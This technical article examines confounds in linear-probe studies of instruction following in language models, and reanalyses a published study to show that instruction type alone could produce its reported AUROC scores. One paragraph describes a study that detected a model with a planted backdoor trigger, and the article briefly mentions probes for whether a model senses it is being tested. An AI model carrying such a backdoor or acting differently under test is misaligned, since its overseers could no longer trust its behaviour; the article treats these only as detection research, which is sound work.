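# Confounds in Probing Studies of Instruction Adherence in Language Models

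## What an instruction-following probe is and what it might be reading

An instruction-following probe is a small classifier that takes numbers from inside a language model and predicts something about an instruction in the prompt, usually whether the model's response obeys it. Probing is older than chat models. Researchers used it widely between 2016 and 2019 to test whether a simple classifier could recover syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length from a network's layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace this history in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models. Probing has since moved from grammar to behaviour. In *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a response would satisfy an instruction. A good score can suggest that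 the model "knows" internally when it is following instructions, but whether that interpretation is correct depends on what else differs between the prompts a model obeys and the prompts it does not.

### From text to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and sends the vectors up through a stack of layers. Each layer makes two additions to the vector at each position: an attention module brings in information from other positions, and then a feed-forward network, the MLP, transforms each position on its own. Leaving aside a rescaling step, Barez and colleagues write the result for layer ℓ as

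h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h′_ℓ is the vector after attention has made its addition and before the MLP has made its own. An activation is the vector h that the model holds at one layer and one token position. The activation at layer 20 is therefore the starting vector plus everything that the first twenty layers have written at that position.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling rule picks one token, the model appends it to the text, and the calculation runs again on the longer text. Attention in these models draws only on the current position and earlier ones, so the vector at position 50 depends only on tokens 1 to 50.

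*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses only the last token position in each prompt and still gets 59,392 numbers per question: a vector of 2,048 numbers for the input embedding and another for each of 28 layers.

### Training a linear probe

To train a probe, a researcher runs the model on a set of prompts, stores the activation at a chosen layer and position, and gives each one a yes-or-no label. The model's weights stay fixed and only the probe learns. Its usual form is logistic regression:

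p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The weights w are a list with one number for each number in h, and b is a constant. The product w · h multiplies each number in the activation by its weight and adds up the results. Adding b gives a total, which the sigmoid function σ maps to a value between 0 and 1, so that p can be used as the probability of "yes". With a toy activation of two numbers, h = (2, −1), weights w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, the total is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and p is 0.82.

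Training adjusts w and b to make the right answers probable. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) describes the standard method, in which the loss is −log p for a "yes" example and −log(1 − p) for a "no" example, and training minimises the average loss plus a penalty on large weights. In the toy case, the loss is 0.20 if the true label is "yes" and 1.70 if it is "no". The vector w is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe's output depends only on how far each activation lies along that direction.

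A probe with 2,048 weights and a few hundred training examples can fit almost any set of labels perfectly, even random ones, so it has to be judged on examples it has not seen. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* also compresses each activation to 16 numbers before fitting the probe, and computes the compression from the training data alone to avoid leaking information from the test data. Control tasks train the same probe on artificial labels to measure how much of its score comes from its ability to fit arbitrary labels.

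According to Barez and colleagues, a probe's success on unseen examples shows only that the activations contain information from which a classifier can recover the label. The model's later layers may not use that information.

### Scoring a probe with AUROC

Most studies in this area report AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Take four conversations in which a model had to answer in JSON, a structured data format with braces and quoted field names. It did so in two of them, and the probe gave those two scores of 0.9 and 0.4. It failed in the other two, which got 0.6 and 0.2. There are four ways to pair a success with a failure:

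| Success scored | Failure scored | Right order? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | yes |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | yes |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | no |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | yes |

The probe orders three of the four pairs correctly, so the AUROC is 0.75. A tied pair would count as half. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a score well below 0.5 means the probe ranks the cases backwards.

Accuracy can differ from AUROC on the same four scores. With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe classifies only the 0.9 and the 0.2 correctly, which is no better than chance. It is more common, and more dangerous, for accuracy to be higher than AUROC. If a model follows nine instructions out of ten, a classifier that always answers "yes" has an accuracy of 90 percent but an AUROC of 0.5, because every pair is a tie. Success rates differ widely between instructions and between models, which is a good reason to prefer AUROC. However,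 a probe can still get a high AUROC by ranking cases correctly for the wrong reason.

### Where adherence labels come from

A probe of adherence requires labels showing which responses satisfied their instructions. Human graders are slow, and a second language model acting as judge makes errors. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, avoided both problems with IFEval, a benchmark containing only instructions that a short program can check. Its 25 instruction types include a minimum word count, a list of forbidden words, a ban on commas, a fixed closing phrase, and a requirement that the entire output be in JSON. Each of its 541 prompts attaches one or more such instructions to an ordinary request. IFEval remains in use. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) reports results on it and on IFBench,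 a harder benchmark with 58 types of instruction that programs can also check.

The programs are deterministic but still make mistakes. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an email that must end with a set phrase about liking cake. A model that writes the phrase in bold has complied by any sensible standard, but the bold markers make an exact text match fail. Zhou and colleagues therefore score every response twice. The strict score checks the response as it stands. The loose score also checks copies with the font markers, the first line or the last line removed, in every combination, and accepts the response if any copy passes. Loose scoring correctly accepts a JSON object that follows a line of small talk, but it also accepts some real failures, such as a response that meets its word limit only after a line is removed.

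The choice between the strict and loose scoring rules changes some labels. Google's PaLM 2 Small followed 55.76 percent of instructions under the strict rule and 59.11 percent under the loose one, based on the same responses. About one instruction in thirty changed from failure to success, so if a probing study does not name its scoring rule, readers cannot tell which label it predicted.

Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, raise a different complaint about IFEval, which splits each prompt into a base request and an instruction but checks only the instruction. A response can therefore pass without doing what the whole prompt asked. For example, an empty JSON object passes the JSON check even if the prompt requested a poem. This is acceptable as long as "adherence" means only satisfying the instruction.

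A larger limitation here is that none of IFEval's 25 instruction types is conditional. "Use no commas", for example, applies to every request. Every IFEval prompt contains an instruction that applies, and only whether the model follows it varies. A probe trained on those labels alone therefore cannot show that a model represents whether an instruction applies.

### Four things a probe could detect

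Operators, the businesses that build services on language models, often put conditional rules in the instructions at the top of every conversation, such as "If the user asks about a refund, answer only in JSON." A probe trained on such conversations might be detecting that the rule is present in the prompt, that it applies to what the user has asked, that the model will follow it, or that the response has followed it.

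Whether a rule is present depends only on the operator's text, but whether it applies also depends on the user's message. *Beyond Similarity* (2026), which builds a system for retrieving the right rules for a task, calls a rule applicable only if the input satisfies its condition, and being on the same topic is not enough. The language model that judges applicability in this system is given each rule's condition but not its action, because it might otherwise select a rule whose action merely looks helpful. Operators sometimes only imply the condition. *AGENTIF* (2025), a benchmark drawn from the system prompts of AI agents, separates conditional rules from those that hold for all responses, and its procedure writes out the condition where a prompt only implies it.

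The remaining two targets, "will follow" and "has followed", both concern adherence. "Will follow" is a forecast of whether the response this model would write to this prompt follows the instruction. The answer is a definite yes or no when the model always picks its most probable token, and a rate when it samples. "Has followed" describes whether existing text follows the instruction, whoever wrote it. The two can disagree when a researcher supplies a ready-made response instead of letting the model write its own.

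| Conversation | Rule present | Rule applies | Model will follow | Response has followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule. The user asks for a refund and gets prose. | no | – | – | – |
| Rule. The user asks about opening hours and gets prose. | yes | no | – | – |
| Rule. The user writes "My refund arrived, thanks. When do you open?" and gets JSON. | yes | no | – | – |
| Rule. The user asks for a refund and gets JSON. | yes | yes | yes | yes |
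| Rule. The user asks for a refund and gets prose. | yes | yes | no | no |
| Rule. The user asks for a refund. The model would write JSON, but a researcher pastes in prose. | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Rule. The user asks for a refund. The model would write prose, but a researcher pastes in JSON. | yes | yes | no | yes |

The difficult case is the customer whose refund has already arrived. The message contains the word "refund" and the answer is in JSON, but the rule does not apply. A probe that responds to the word or the format will wrongly classify this case as positive, and researchers cannot detect the error using a data set without such conversations.

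Using dashes is also a choice. It is safer to give no adherence label to answers outside the refund rule's scope, such as a prose answer about opening hours. Logicians would say that such an answer satisfies the rule, because the rule sets no requirement for it, but counting these answers as successes causes a problem in the data, as the arithmetic below shows.

### Which token positions can carry which label

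Because attention runs only backwards, a token's activation can contain information only from that token and earlier ones. Activations on the words of the refund rule can encode its presence, and perhaps how hard such rules usually are for this model. They cannot encode its applicability, because the user's message comes later. Activations can encode applicability only from the point in that message where the user has said enough to settle the rule's condition. If the operator's rule came after the user's message, even the activation on the user's word "refund" could not encode applicability, because the rule would not have appeared yet.

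Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, followed this process in small open models with rules such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". They copied activations from one run into another, layer by layer, and checked whether the answer changed. In Google's Gemma-3-4B, copying the activation at the number itself changed the answer most often at layers 14 and 15, with flip probabilities of 0.83 and 0.75, and had no effect by layer 20. At the last token of the prompt, the outcome of the test appeared at layers 21 and 22. The model had evaluated the condition at the number's position and then moved the result to the last token, where it would write the answer. A probe for applicability could therefore fail at one position and layer even though the information is present at another.

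Researchers most often probe the last token of the prompt, which Heo and colleagues call the "first token". It comes after the rule and the user's message, so it can encode whether the rule is present, whether it applies, and whether the model is likely to follow it. The response has not been written yet, so the probe cannot detect adherence from the response itself. Chat models also insert a few formatting markers between the user's message and the response, and these can be probed too. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trains a separate probe at each layer and each of these positions, picks one, and runs it on the test set only once. The separate test matters because the best of several hundred probes will look good partly by luck on the data used to choose it.

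Predicting the next token well can require some preparation for the tokens after it, so a model's activations may contain information about a response before the response begins. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) tests for this by training probes to predict the token that a model will produce several places later, and comparing them with a baseline that uses only token frequencies. In *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026), probes on activations from before the response predict its length, accounting for between 51 and 93 percent of the variation, depending on the model. A probe at the last prompt token could therefore predict adherence in principle, but the second result shows that it might do so by relying on expected length.

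Once the response begins, activations can start to carry information about whether the model has followed the instruction. How soon this happens depends on the instruction. When the instruction is to answer only in JSON, a single word of prose outside the braces shows failure, but success cannot be confirmed until the final brace. When the instruction is to include a keyword, success can be confirmed early, but failure only at the end of the response. A probe in the middle of a response therefore predicts a mixture of settled and unsettled outcomes. Some studies average activations over many tokens, which combines positions with different information into one vector.

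A probe's position also affects how closely its score tracks the model's behaviour. Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, gave models five yes-or-no judgement tasks, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, and trained probes to recover the correct judgement from the tokens of the sentence and, separately, from the tokens of the answer. Across models, tasks and prompt styles, probe accuracy on the sentence tokens had almost no relation to how well the models answered (a rank correlation of −0.15, where 0 is no relation and 1 is the same order). On the answer tokens, the correlation was 0.62. When they placed the instruction after the sentence, where it could not influence the sentence tokens, probe accuracy on those tokens hardly changed. A probe on the user's words may therefore recover what the user is asking without revealing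 much about what the model will do.

The backward-only rule limits probes more sharply when somebody other than the model wrote the responses in a data set. Suppose the refund prompt is paired with two ready-made answers, one in JSON and one in prose. The text before the answer is identical in the two examples, so every activation before the answer is identical too, and any probe reading those activations must give both examples the same score. The AUROC on such pairs is therefore exactly 0.5, even if the activations fully encode the answer the model itself would have written.

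Rocchetti and Ferrara trained probes on nine kinds of instruction in three models and plotted accuracy against progress through the response. Accuracy stayed near 0.5 on the markers before the response, rose to between 0.85 and 0.95 within it, and peaked at the token that closes it. They conclude that models monitor constraints as they write and do little planning beforehand. However, their data mix text generated by language models with text from existing data sets, and deliberately include fluent responses that break the instruction. If the probed model did not write a response itself from that prompt, its activations before the response could not have predicted the label, so a score of 0.5 there is not evidence against planning. Heo and colleagues labelled the models' own responses and did find scores above chance before the response. The two results are compatible because Rocchetti and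 Ferrara largely tested whether probes can detect that a response has followed the instruction, while Heo and colleagues tested whether probes can predict that the model will follow it.

A probe can also be used to check a data set of responses that the model being probed did not generate. If the probe scores above 0.5 before the response starts, the prompts must differ between the two classes, which is a flaw in the data.

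### What a confound is

A confound is a feature Z that correlates with the label Y in the data and can be read from the activations. A probe trained to predict Y can then score as well as Z allows, even if the model doesn't represent Y. Barez and colleagues give an old example from grammar: common and rare words differ in their typical parts of speech, so a probe for part of speech can achieve some accuracy by reading word frequency.

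For a yes-or-no feature, "as well as Z allows" has an exact value. A probe that reads Z and nothing else reaches

AUROC = ½ + ½ × [P(Z | Y = yes) − P(Z | Y = no)]

which is half the gap between how often the feature occurs among positives and among negatives, added to chance. (If Z is more common among negatives, the probe simply turns its scores around.)

The logician's way of counting can inflate a probe's AUROC because it counts every conversation where the rule does not apply as a success. For example, if the refund rule does not apply in 100 of 200 conversations, and the model obeys it in 60 of the other 100, there are 160 successes and 40 failures. If Z is "the user is not asking about a refund", it holds for 100 of the 160 successes, or 62.5 percent, and for none of the failures. The formula then gives an AUROC of 0.5 + 0.31 = 0.81. Many papers would present that score as a finding,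 but a probe can reach it by telling refund questions from other questions, with no information about whether the model will comply when the rule applies. Removing the conversations where the rule does not apply eliminates this route to a high score.

Testing on unseen examples does not catch the problem, because the same procedure produced the training and test sets, so Z is correlated with Y in both. A very high score does not rule it out either. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of a model with a planted backdoor, which behaved normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt. A simple detector, built from the contrast between "yes" and "no" answers to a question about doing something dangerous, picked out the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99. MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute this to the large difference between triggered and ordinary activations,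 which would show up along many directions. The detector works, and that may be enough for catching backdoors, but its score is poor evidence that the direction represents "doing something dangerous".

In studies of instruction following, four confounds deserve suspicion before any others.

- **Difficulty:** models obey easy instructions on easy tasks more often, so a probe that reads how hard a prompt is will rank successes above failures.
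- **Length:** prompts with more demands tend to be longer and to fail more often, which is why *LLMs Encode Their Failures* sets its probes against a baseline that has only the prompt's word count.
- **Shared words:** when the two classes of prompt come from different templates or sources, their wording gives the label away, as Noël (2026) found in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* for probes meant to detect whether a model senses that it is being tested.
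- **Output format:** every obedient answer under the refund rule is in JSON, so a probe may be reading the format and not the rule, a worry that led *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) to vary the format of its prompts independently of their purpose.

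## How much instruction type alone explains in a published probe

Instruction type can be a confound too. Models follow some types of instruction far more often than others, so a probe that only detects the type can still rank successes above failures. Heo and colleagues report both the probe's scores and each model's success rate on each type. We can use the success rates alone to calculate the AUROC of a classifier whose only input is the instruction type. For all four models in the study, that AUROC is at least as high as the probe's.

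### The data set and the probe

IFEval gives each of its instruction types a separate set of about 20 tasks, so a probe trained on it could mistake features of the task for features of the instruction. Heo and colleagues built a new data set, IFEval-simple, to separate the two. They kept five instruction types, used GPT-4 to generate 100 tasks similar to IFEval's, and paired every type with every task. One task is to write a resume for a software engineer, and its five instructions are typical:

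| Instruction type | Instruction for the resume task |
|---|---|
| Include keywords | Use "skills", "technology" and "career" |
| Forbidden words | Do not use "resume", "software", "engineer" or "experience" |
| Keyword frequency | Use "qualifications" at least twice |
| Closing phrase | End with one exact sentence about innovative projects |
| Placeholders | Include at least five placeholders in square brackets |

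The details change with the task. A joke about programmers, for example, has to avoid the words "joke" and "programmers".

The design crosses task with instruction type, so knowing the task doesn't help predict the type. However, the probe has to predict success, and the design doesn't make success independent of type. If a model nearly always repeats a word twice when instructed to but rarely avoids a forbidden word, the type predicts the success label on every task.

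The four models were LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-13B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3-mini, all small open models that are now several generations old. All four generated the most probable token at each step. Heo and colleagues stored activations from three layers at three positions: the last token of the prompt (which they call the "first token"), a token in the middle of the response, and the response's last token. Their "early" layer was layer 14 in three of the models and layer 16 of 40 in LLaMA-2-13B, so it was nearly halfway through each model.

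They then tested a linear probe in two ways. For unseen tasks, they trained it on 70 of the 100 tasks and tested it on the other 30, with all five instruction types on both sides of the split. For unseen types, they trained it on four types, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each type had had its turn. These are the AUROC scores at the early layer:

| Model | Unseen tasks, first token | Unseen tasks, last token | Unseen types, first token |
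|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.55 |

In the middle of the response, the scores on unseen tasks were only 0.54 to 0.58. Heo and colleagues suggest that activations there mostly carry information about the next token.

The paper concludes from the first column that models may already "know" whether they will follow an instruction before they start to write. Its published abstract defines this weakly, counting a model as "knowing internally" if its activations contain information that correlates with success. Instruction type correlates with success, so a model that merely represents which type of instruction it has received would meet this definition. A version from October 2024 made the stronger claim that the probe's direction captures "a fundamental aspect of instruction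 adherence", but the final version dropped that wording.

The similar scores at the first and last tokens are also a little odd if the probe detects adherence. The outcome is settled by the last token, and Rocchetti and Ferrara's probes did best there, but those of Heo and colleagues did slightly worse there than at the first token. A feature of the prompt that stays the same throughout, such as the instruction type, would give similar scores at both ends. This is only suggestive, since the model's compliance could also be determined early and remain encoded to the end.

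### Unseen types and scores far below chance

The near-chance scores on unseen types might have come from training on only four types. Heo and colleagues tested this with an expanded data set of 23 instruction types, each paired with 20 tasks. It covers eight of IFEval's nine categories, omitting the one that combines instructions, where a response can satisfy one demand and fail another. They held out each category in turn. The average AUROC at the first token and early layer was 0.52 for LLaMA-2-7B, 0.44 for LLaMA-2-13B, 0.54 for Mistral-7B and 0.57 for Phi-3-mini.

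Heo and colleagues describe these results as close to chance, which is true of the averages but not of the individual scores. LLaMA-2-13B's probe scored 0.12 on instructions to answer in a particular language, and Phi-3-mini's scored 0.13 on detectable content, which means placeholders and postscripts. Mistral-7B's scored 0.94 on instructions to avoid commas.

Small samples could produce most of these extremes. The language category has one instruction type and therefore 20 prompts. LLaMA-2-13B followed 10 percent of them, giving two successes and 18 failures, or 36 success-failure pairs. A probe that scored those responses at random would get an AUROC of 0.12 or lower about one time in twenty. The paper reports 30 scores for this layer and position, so one or two results like that are to be expected. Mistral-7B's 0.94 depends on even fewer successes, because the model obeyed the comma ban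 only 6 percent of the time, or about once in 20 prompts. With one success, the AUROC is the share of failures that the success outranks.

Probe scores are unstable when a category has very few failures. LLaMA-2-7B succeeded on 98 percent of the start-and-end prompts, so there was probably one failure among 40. The probe scored 0.70 on this category at the first token and 0.29 at the last.

The low scores also appear at later layers. Phi-3-mini's score on detectable content is 0.13 at the earliest of the three layers, then 0.11 and 0.10 at the two later ones. This consistency is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the same two or three failures determine all three scores.

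The other possible explanation is a reversed feature, one that is associated with success in the training types but with failure in the new one. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which compares probes for errors with the confidence that models express, treats an AUROC below 0.5 as an inverted signal. Suppose the training data include a type that requires certain words, which the model usually follows, and a type that bans words, which it usually breaks. A probe might learn to predict failure for prompts that resemble a ban. If the model usually follows the bans in the held-out category, the probe will rank those successes at the bottom.

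LLaMA-2-13B's score of 0.28 on changes of case is harder to attribute to chance than the 0.12. The category contains three instruction types, such as writing everything in capitals or everything in lower case, so there should be about 60 responses, and the model succeeded on 70 percent of them. With 42 successes and 18 failures, a random score would be at least as far from 0.5 as 0.28 is less than one time in a hundred. The three types may differ in success rate, and a probe that sorts prompts by type could then have ranked the types in the wrong order. The success rate for each type would settle this, but the paper gives only the category's average.

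### Steering and the phrasing analysis

Heo and colleagues also tested whether the probe's direction affects what the models write. They took the weight vector D of a probe trained on all of IFEval-simple and added a multiple of it to the activation at the first token in the last layer:

h_new = h + αD

They chose the strength α for each model and instruction type on a tenth of the data, and settled on values between 0.1 and 0.3. The comparison was with random directions. The success rates were:

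| Model | Unmodified | Random direction | Probe's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

In one example, a model had to include three keywords in a resume. It used one of them before steering and all three after. GPT-4 graded the quality of the responses from 0 to 9, and the share of successful responses with high grades stayed the same or rose slightly in every model.

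The gains are real but small. LLaMA-2-7B gains two percentage points, or about ten responses out of 500. The gains look larger when steering is compared with random directions instead of the unmodified model, because random directions lowered the success rate. Phi-3-mini's success rate is 11 points higher with the probe's direction than with a random one, but the probe's direction raised it by only three points, while the random direction lowered it by eight. LLaMA-2-13B has the same 11-point gap, seven points of which come from the random direction lowering the success rate, and the random result varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 0.12).

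Heo and colleagues trained the steering probe on the same prompts they later steered. They report that training on 70 percent of the data and steering the rest gave similar, slightly worse results, so the overlap probably matters little. A larger concern is that a direction can influence the output without representing adherence, so a gain in success may not show what the direction represents.

In their last experiment, they tried to find what the probe's direction represents. They rewrote each of 20 prompts that forbade certain words in three ways: replacing the task with one of different familiarity, relaxing the instruction's demands to make it easier, and rephrasing the prompt without changing its content. For each kind of change, they averaged the activations of five versions and subtracted the original prompt's activation. They then compared the resulting vector with the probe's direction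 by cosine similarity (1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles). In LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-2-13B, the vector for rephrasing was closer to the probe's direction than the vectors for familiarity or difficulty were.

Heo and colleagues infer that adherence depends on how a prompt is phrased, and offer this as a reason why prompt engineering works. Their evidence comes from 20 prompts, one instruction type and two related models. Their familiarity test uses perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. Familiar text normally has low perplexity, but Heo and colleagues state the opposite, so it is unclear whether the new tasks were more or less familiar than the old ones.

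Every prompt in this experiment also belonged to the same instruction type, so the experiment could not have revealed whether the probe detects instruction type. The result would fit such a probe quite well, because the five types in IFEval-simple differ in wording, and a probe that distinguishes them by wording would also react to rewording within a type.

### Scoring every response by its type

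The success rates that Heo and colleagues list for IFEval-simple differ enormously between types:

| Instruction type | LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-2-13B | Mistral-7B | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden words | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Closing phrase | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Placeholders | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Include keywords | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Keyword frequency | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

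Such gaps also appear on the original IFEval, where Phi-3-mini followed 97 percent of instructions about language and 11 percent of bans on commas. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) lists success rates by type for GPT-4o, a much stronger model, measured with the same checking programs that Zhou and colleagues used.

A classifier could ignore the activations and score each prompt by the success rate listed in the table for its instruction type. For LLaMA-2-7B, for example, every forbidden-words prompt would get 0.19 and every closing-phrase prompt would get 0.24. This text-only baseline is very crude because it uses only one fact about the prompt. Its AUROC can be calculated from the table, but the paper does not include this calculation, so the result given here is this reference's own.

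Put the types in order from the lowest success rate to the highest. A success of a given type outranks all failures of lower types and ties with failures of its own type, and each tie counts as half. Therefore

AUROC = Σ over types of (share of successes) × (share of failures in lower types + ½ × share of failures in the same type)

For LLaMA-2-7B, the steps are:

| Instruction type | Share of all successes | Share of all failures | Failures outranked, ties as half | Product |
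|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden words | 0.066 | 0.377 | 0.189 | 0.012 |
| Closing phrase | 0.083 | 0.355 | 0.555 | 0.046 |
| Placeholders | 0.269 | 0.109 | 0.786 | 0.212 |
| Include keywords | 0.279 | 0.095 | 0.889 | 0.248 |
| Keyword frequency | 0.303 | 0.064 | 0.968 | 0.294 |

In the fourth row, for example, a randomly chosen success has a 27.9 percent chance of being a response that included its keywords. Such a success outranks every failure on forbidden words, closing phrases and placeholders, which make up 84.1 percent of all failures. It ties with failures of its own type, which make up another 9.5 percent. Counting ties as half gives 88.9 percent, and multiplying that by 27.9 percent gives 0.248. The last column adds up to 0.81.

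The probe scored 0.77. A single yes-or-no feature, whether the instruction is one of the three types that LLaMA-2-7B usually follows, would score slightly higher. Those types contain 85 percent of the model's successes and 27 percent of its failures, so the formula for a yes-or-no confound gives 0.5 + ½ × (0.85 − 0.27) = 0.79.

The same calculation for the other models gives the following results:

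| Model | Type only | Probe, unseen tasks | Pairs within one type |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.81 | 0.77 | 13% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.85 | 0.83 | 11% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.79 | 0.74 | 14% |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.91 | 0.88 | 9% |

The type-only score is 0.02 to 0.05 higher than the probe's for every model. The models rank in the same order on both scores, with Phi-3-mini first and Mistral-7B last. If the probe does read instruction type, it is unsurprising that it scores slightly below the lookup table, because it has to learn the types from only about 350 training examples.

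Instruction type could also explain the paper's scatter plots, which project first-token activations onto two dimensions and colour them by success or failure. With only the three keyword types included, successes and failures separated visibly, which Heo and colleagues took as support for a consistent adherence direction across tasks. In LLaMA-2-7B, however, forbidden words account for 70 percent of the failures among these three types, and the other two types account for 90 percent of the successes. If activations simply cluster by instruction type, the plot will therefore separate successes from failures. With all five types included, the separation became less clear. Clustering by type could produce this too, because the failures would be spread mainly over two clusters, forbidden words and closing phrases, and the successes over the other three.

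### Why the pooled score is nearly blind to adherence within a type

The final column of the table gives the share of success-failure pairs in which both responses belong to the same instruction type. For LLaMA-2-7B, it is 13 percent. The other 87 percent consist of responses to different instruction types, such as a resume that used its required keywords and a joke that contained a forbidden word. In these pairs, instruction type alone is usually enough to rank the success above the failure.

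The mathematics comes from research on fairness. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, defined a cross-group AUROC, the chance that a positive case from one group outranks a negative case from another. They showed that the overall AUROC is a weighted combination of such cross-group scores and the ordinary scores within each group. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a study of bias in medical data, writes the formula out for two groups. For any number of instruction types it becomes

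AUROC = Σ_i Σ_j P(type i | success) × P(type j | failure) × A_ij

where A_ij is the chance that a success of type i outranks a failure of type j. The within-type scores are the terms A_ii. The lookup table has A_ij = 1 whenever type i has the higher success rate, 0 whenever it has the lower one, and A_ii = ½ for every type.

With LLaMA-2-7B's numbers, a probe that identified the instruction type but ranked responses at random within each type would have a pooled AUROC of 0.81. Ranking responses perfectly within each type would raise this by only 0.07, to 0.88.

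The published 0.77 is therefore consistent with almost any within-type score. The probe could reach it by ordering 81 percent of the cross-type pairs correctly while scoring at chance within types, or by ordering 74 percent correctly while scoring perfectly within types.

Pooled AUROC can also make a probe look too weak. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, construct a score that ranks cases perfectly within each group but orders the groups almost entirely by an arbitrary number. With five equally common groups and equal success rates, its pooled AUROC is 0.6. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) makes the same point: inconsistent rankings between clusters of data can lower the global AUC of a classifier that works well within each cluster.

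When Heo and colleagues held out one of the five instruction types, every test response belonged to that type, so the AUROC came entirely from within-type pairs. A probe that detects only instruction type should score about 0.5 on this test and about 0.8 on unseen tasks, where all five types were present. Such a probe would therefore produce roughly the observed fall from 0.77 to 0.52. The fall does not necessarily mean that each type has its own representation of adherence, because the two tests differ both in the kind of pairs they contain and in whether the probe was trained on the type being tested.

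### What the calculation assumes

The match shows that instruction type would be enough to produce the published scores, but not that the probe uses type. Two quantities can have similar AUROCs and still rank the responses differently, so a probe could reach 0.77 using information about each individual response and very little about type. The probe could plausibly be using type, because instructions of the same type are worded similarly from task to task. Anyone with the probe's outputs could check this by measuring how much of the variation in its scores lies between types.

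The calculation also assumes that Heo and colleagues trained one probe on all five types and calculated one AUROC over all of them. Most of the text supports this. They describe splitting the data only by task, and they attribute the spread of the unseen-task scores to random seeds but the spread of the unseen-type scores to differences between types. However, in one passage they say the probes work well across tasks "when the instruction type remains consistent", and give the example of a probe trained on a single type. If they trained a separate probe for each type and averaged the scores, then 0.77 is already a within-type result and the type-only calculation does not apply to it. They promise to release their code, which should settle the question. This is the first thing to check before citing either number.

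Phi-3-mini's five success rates average 0.65, but the steering results give its unmodified success rate as 0.71. The two figures agree to two decimal places for the other three models (0.57, 0.61 and 0.58), so Phi-3-mini's steering results may come from a different set of responses. Phi-3-mini also never failed at keyword frequency, and the tests on unseen types left that type out for lack of failures. If the probe's data also left it out, the type-only score falls from 0.91 to 0.88, the same as the probe's score.

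A smaller flaw is that the lookup table uses success rates from all the tasks, including those in the probe's test set. A strict comparison would estimate the rates on the 70 training tasks and apply them to the other 30. This should make little difference, because only the order of the types matters and the large gap between the two hard types and the three easy ones would remain under any reasonable split. In LLaMA-2-7B, swapping two neighbouring types on the same side of that gap lowers the score by about 0.01 at most.

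### AUROC within each type

Calculating the probe's AUROC within each instruction type, on unseen tasks, would settle whether the probe has learned anything beyond instruction type. A probe that has learned only the types will score about 0.5 on this test, even if its pooled score is high. The test uses the existing probe's outputs, sorted by type, and requires no new responses or training.

The five results can reasonably be combined with a plain average, which gives each type the same weight, or a pair-weighted average, which gives more weight to types with many success-failure pairs. A study should choose one in advance, because rankings can depend on the choice of measure. Movahhedrad and colleagues compared 35 methods for estimating a language model's uncertainty, using 11,019 answers from four question sets. In 66 comparisons between two methods, one won on each set separately but lost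 when they mixed the sets in certain proportions. They consider averaging within-task scores appropriate when rankings are used only within a task, and a pooled score appropriate when one ranking has to serve all tasks. By the same reasoning, the pooled score suits an operator who wants an alarm for likely failures of any kind and doesn't mind if it mostly identifies difficult instruction types. The within-type score is the relevant one for the claim that a model represents its own adherence.

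Sample size limits how small an effect the test can detect. In a single split with 30 test tasks, LLaMA-2-7B would have about six successes on forbidden words, and the AUROC of a random score would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.13. Rotating the split so that every task is tested once reduces the standard deviation to about 0.07 for that type. For the average over the five types, it is about 0.03 if the types are treated as independent. An average within-type AUROC of 0.60 would then be convincingly above chance, but 0.53 would not. Phi-3-mini has no within-type score for keyword frequency because it has no failures on that type.

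Researchers can instead balance the data before training by keeping equal numbers of successes and failures for each type and discarding the rest. Type then no longer predicts the label, so the lookup table scores exactly 0.5 and learning the types doesn't help the probe. However, this would cut LLaMA-2-7B's responses from about 510 to about 204, with only 14 successes and 14 failures for keyword frequency. Shuffling the labels within each type checks for the same problem without discarding any responses.

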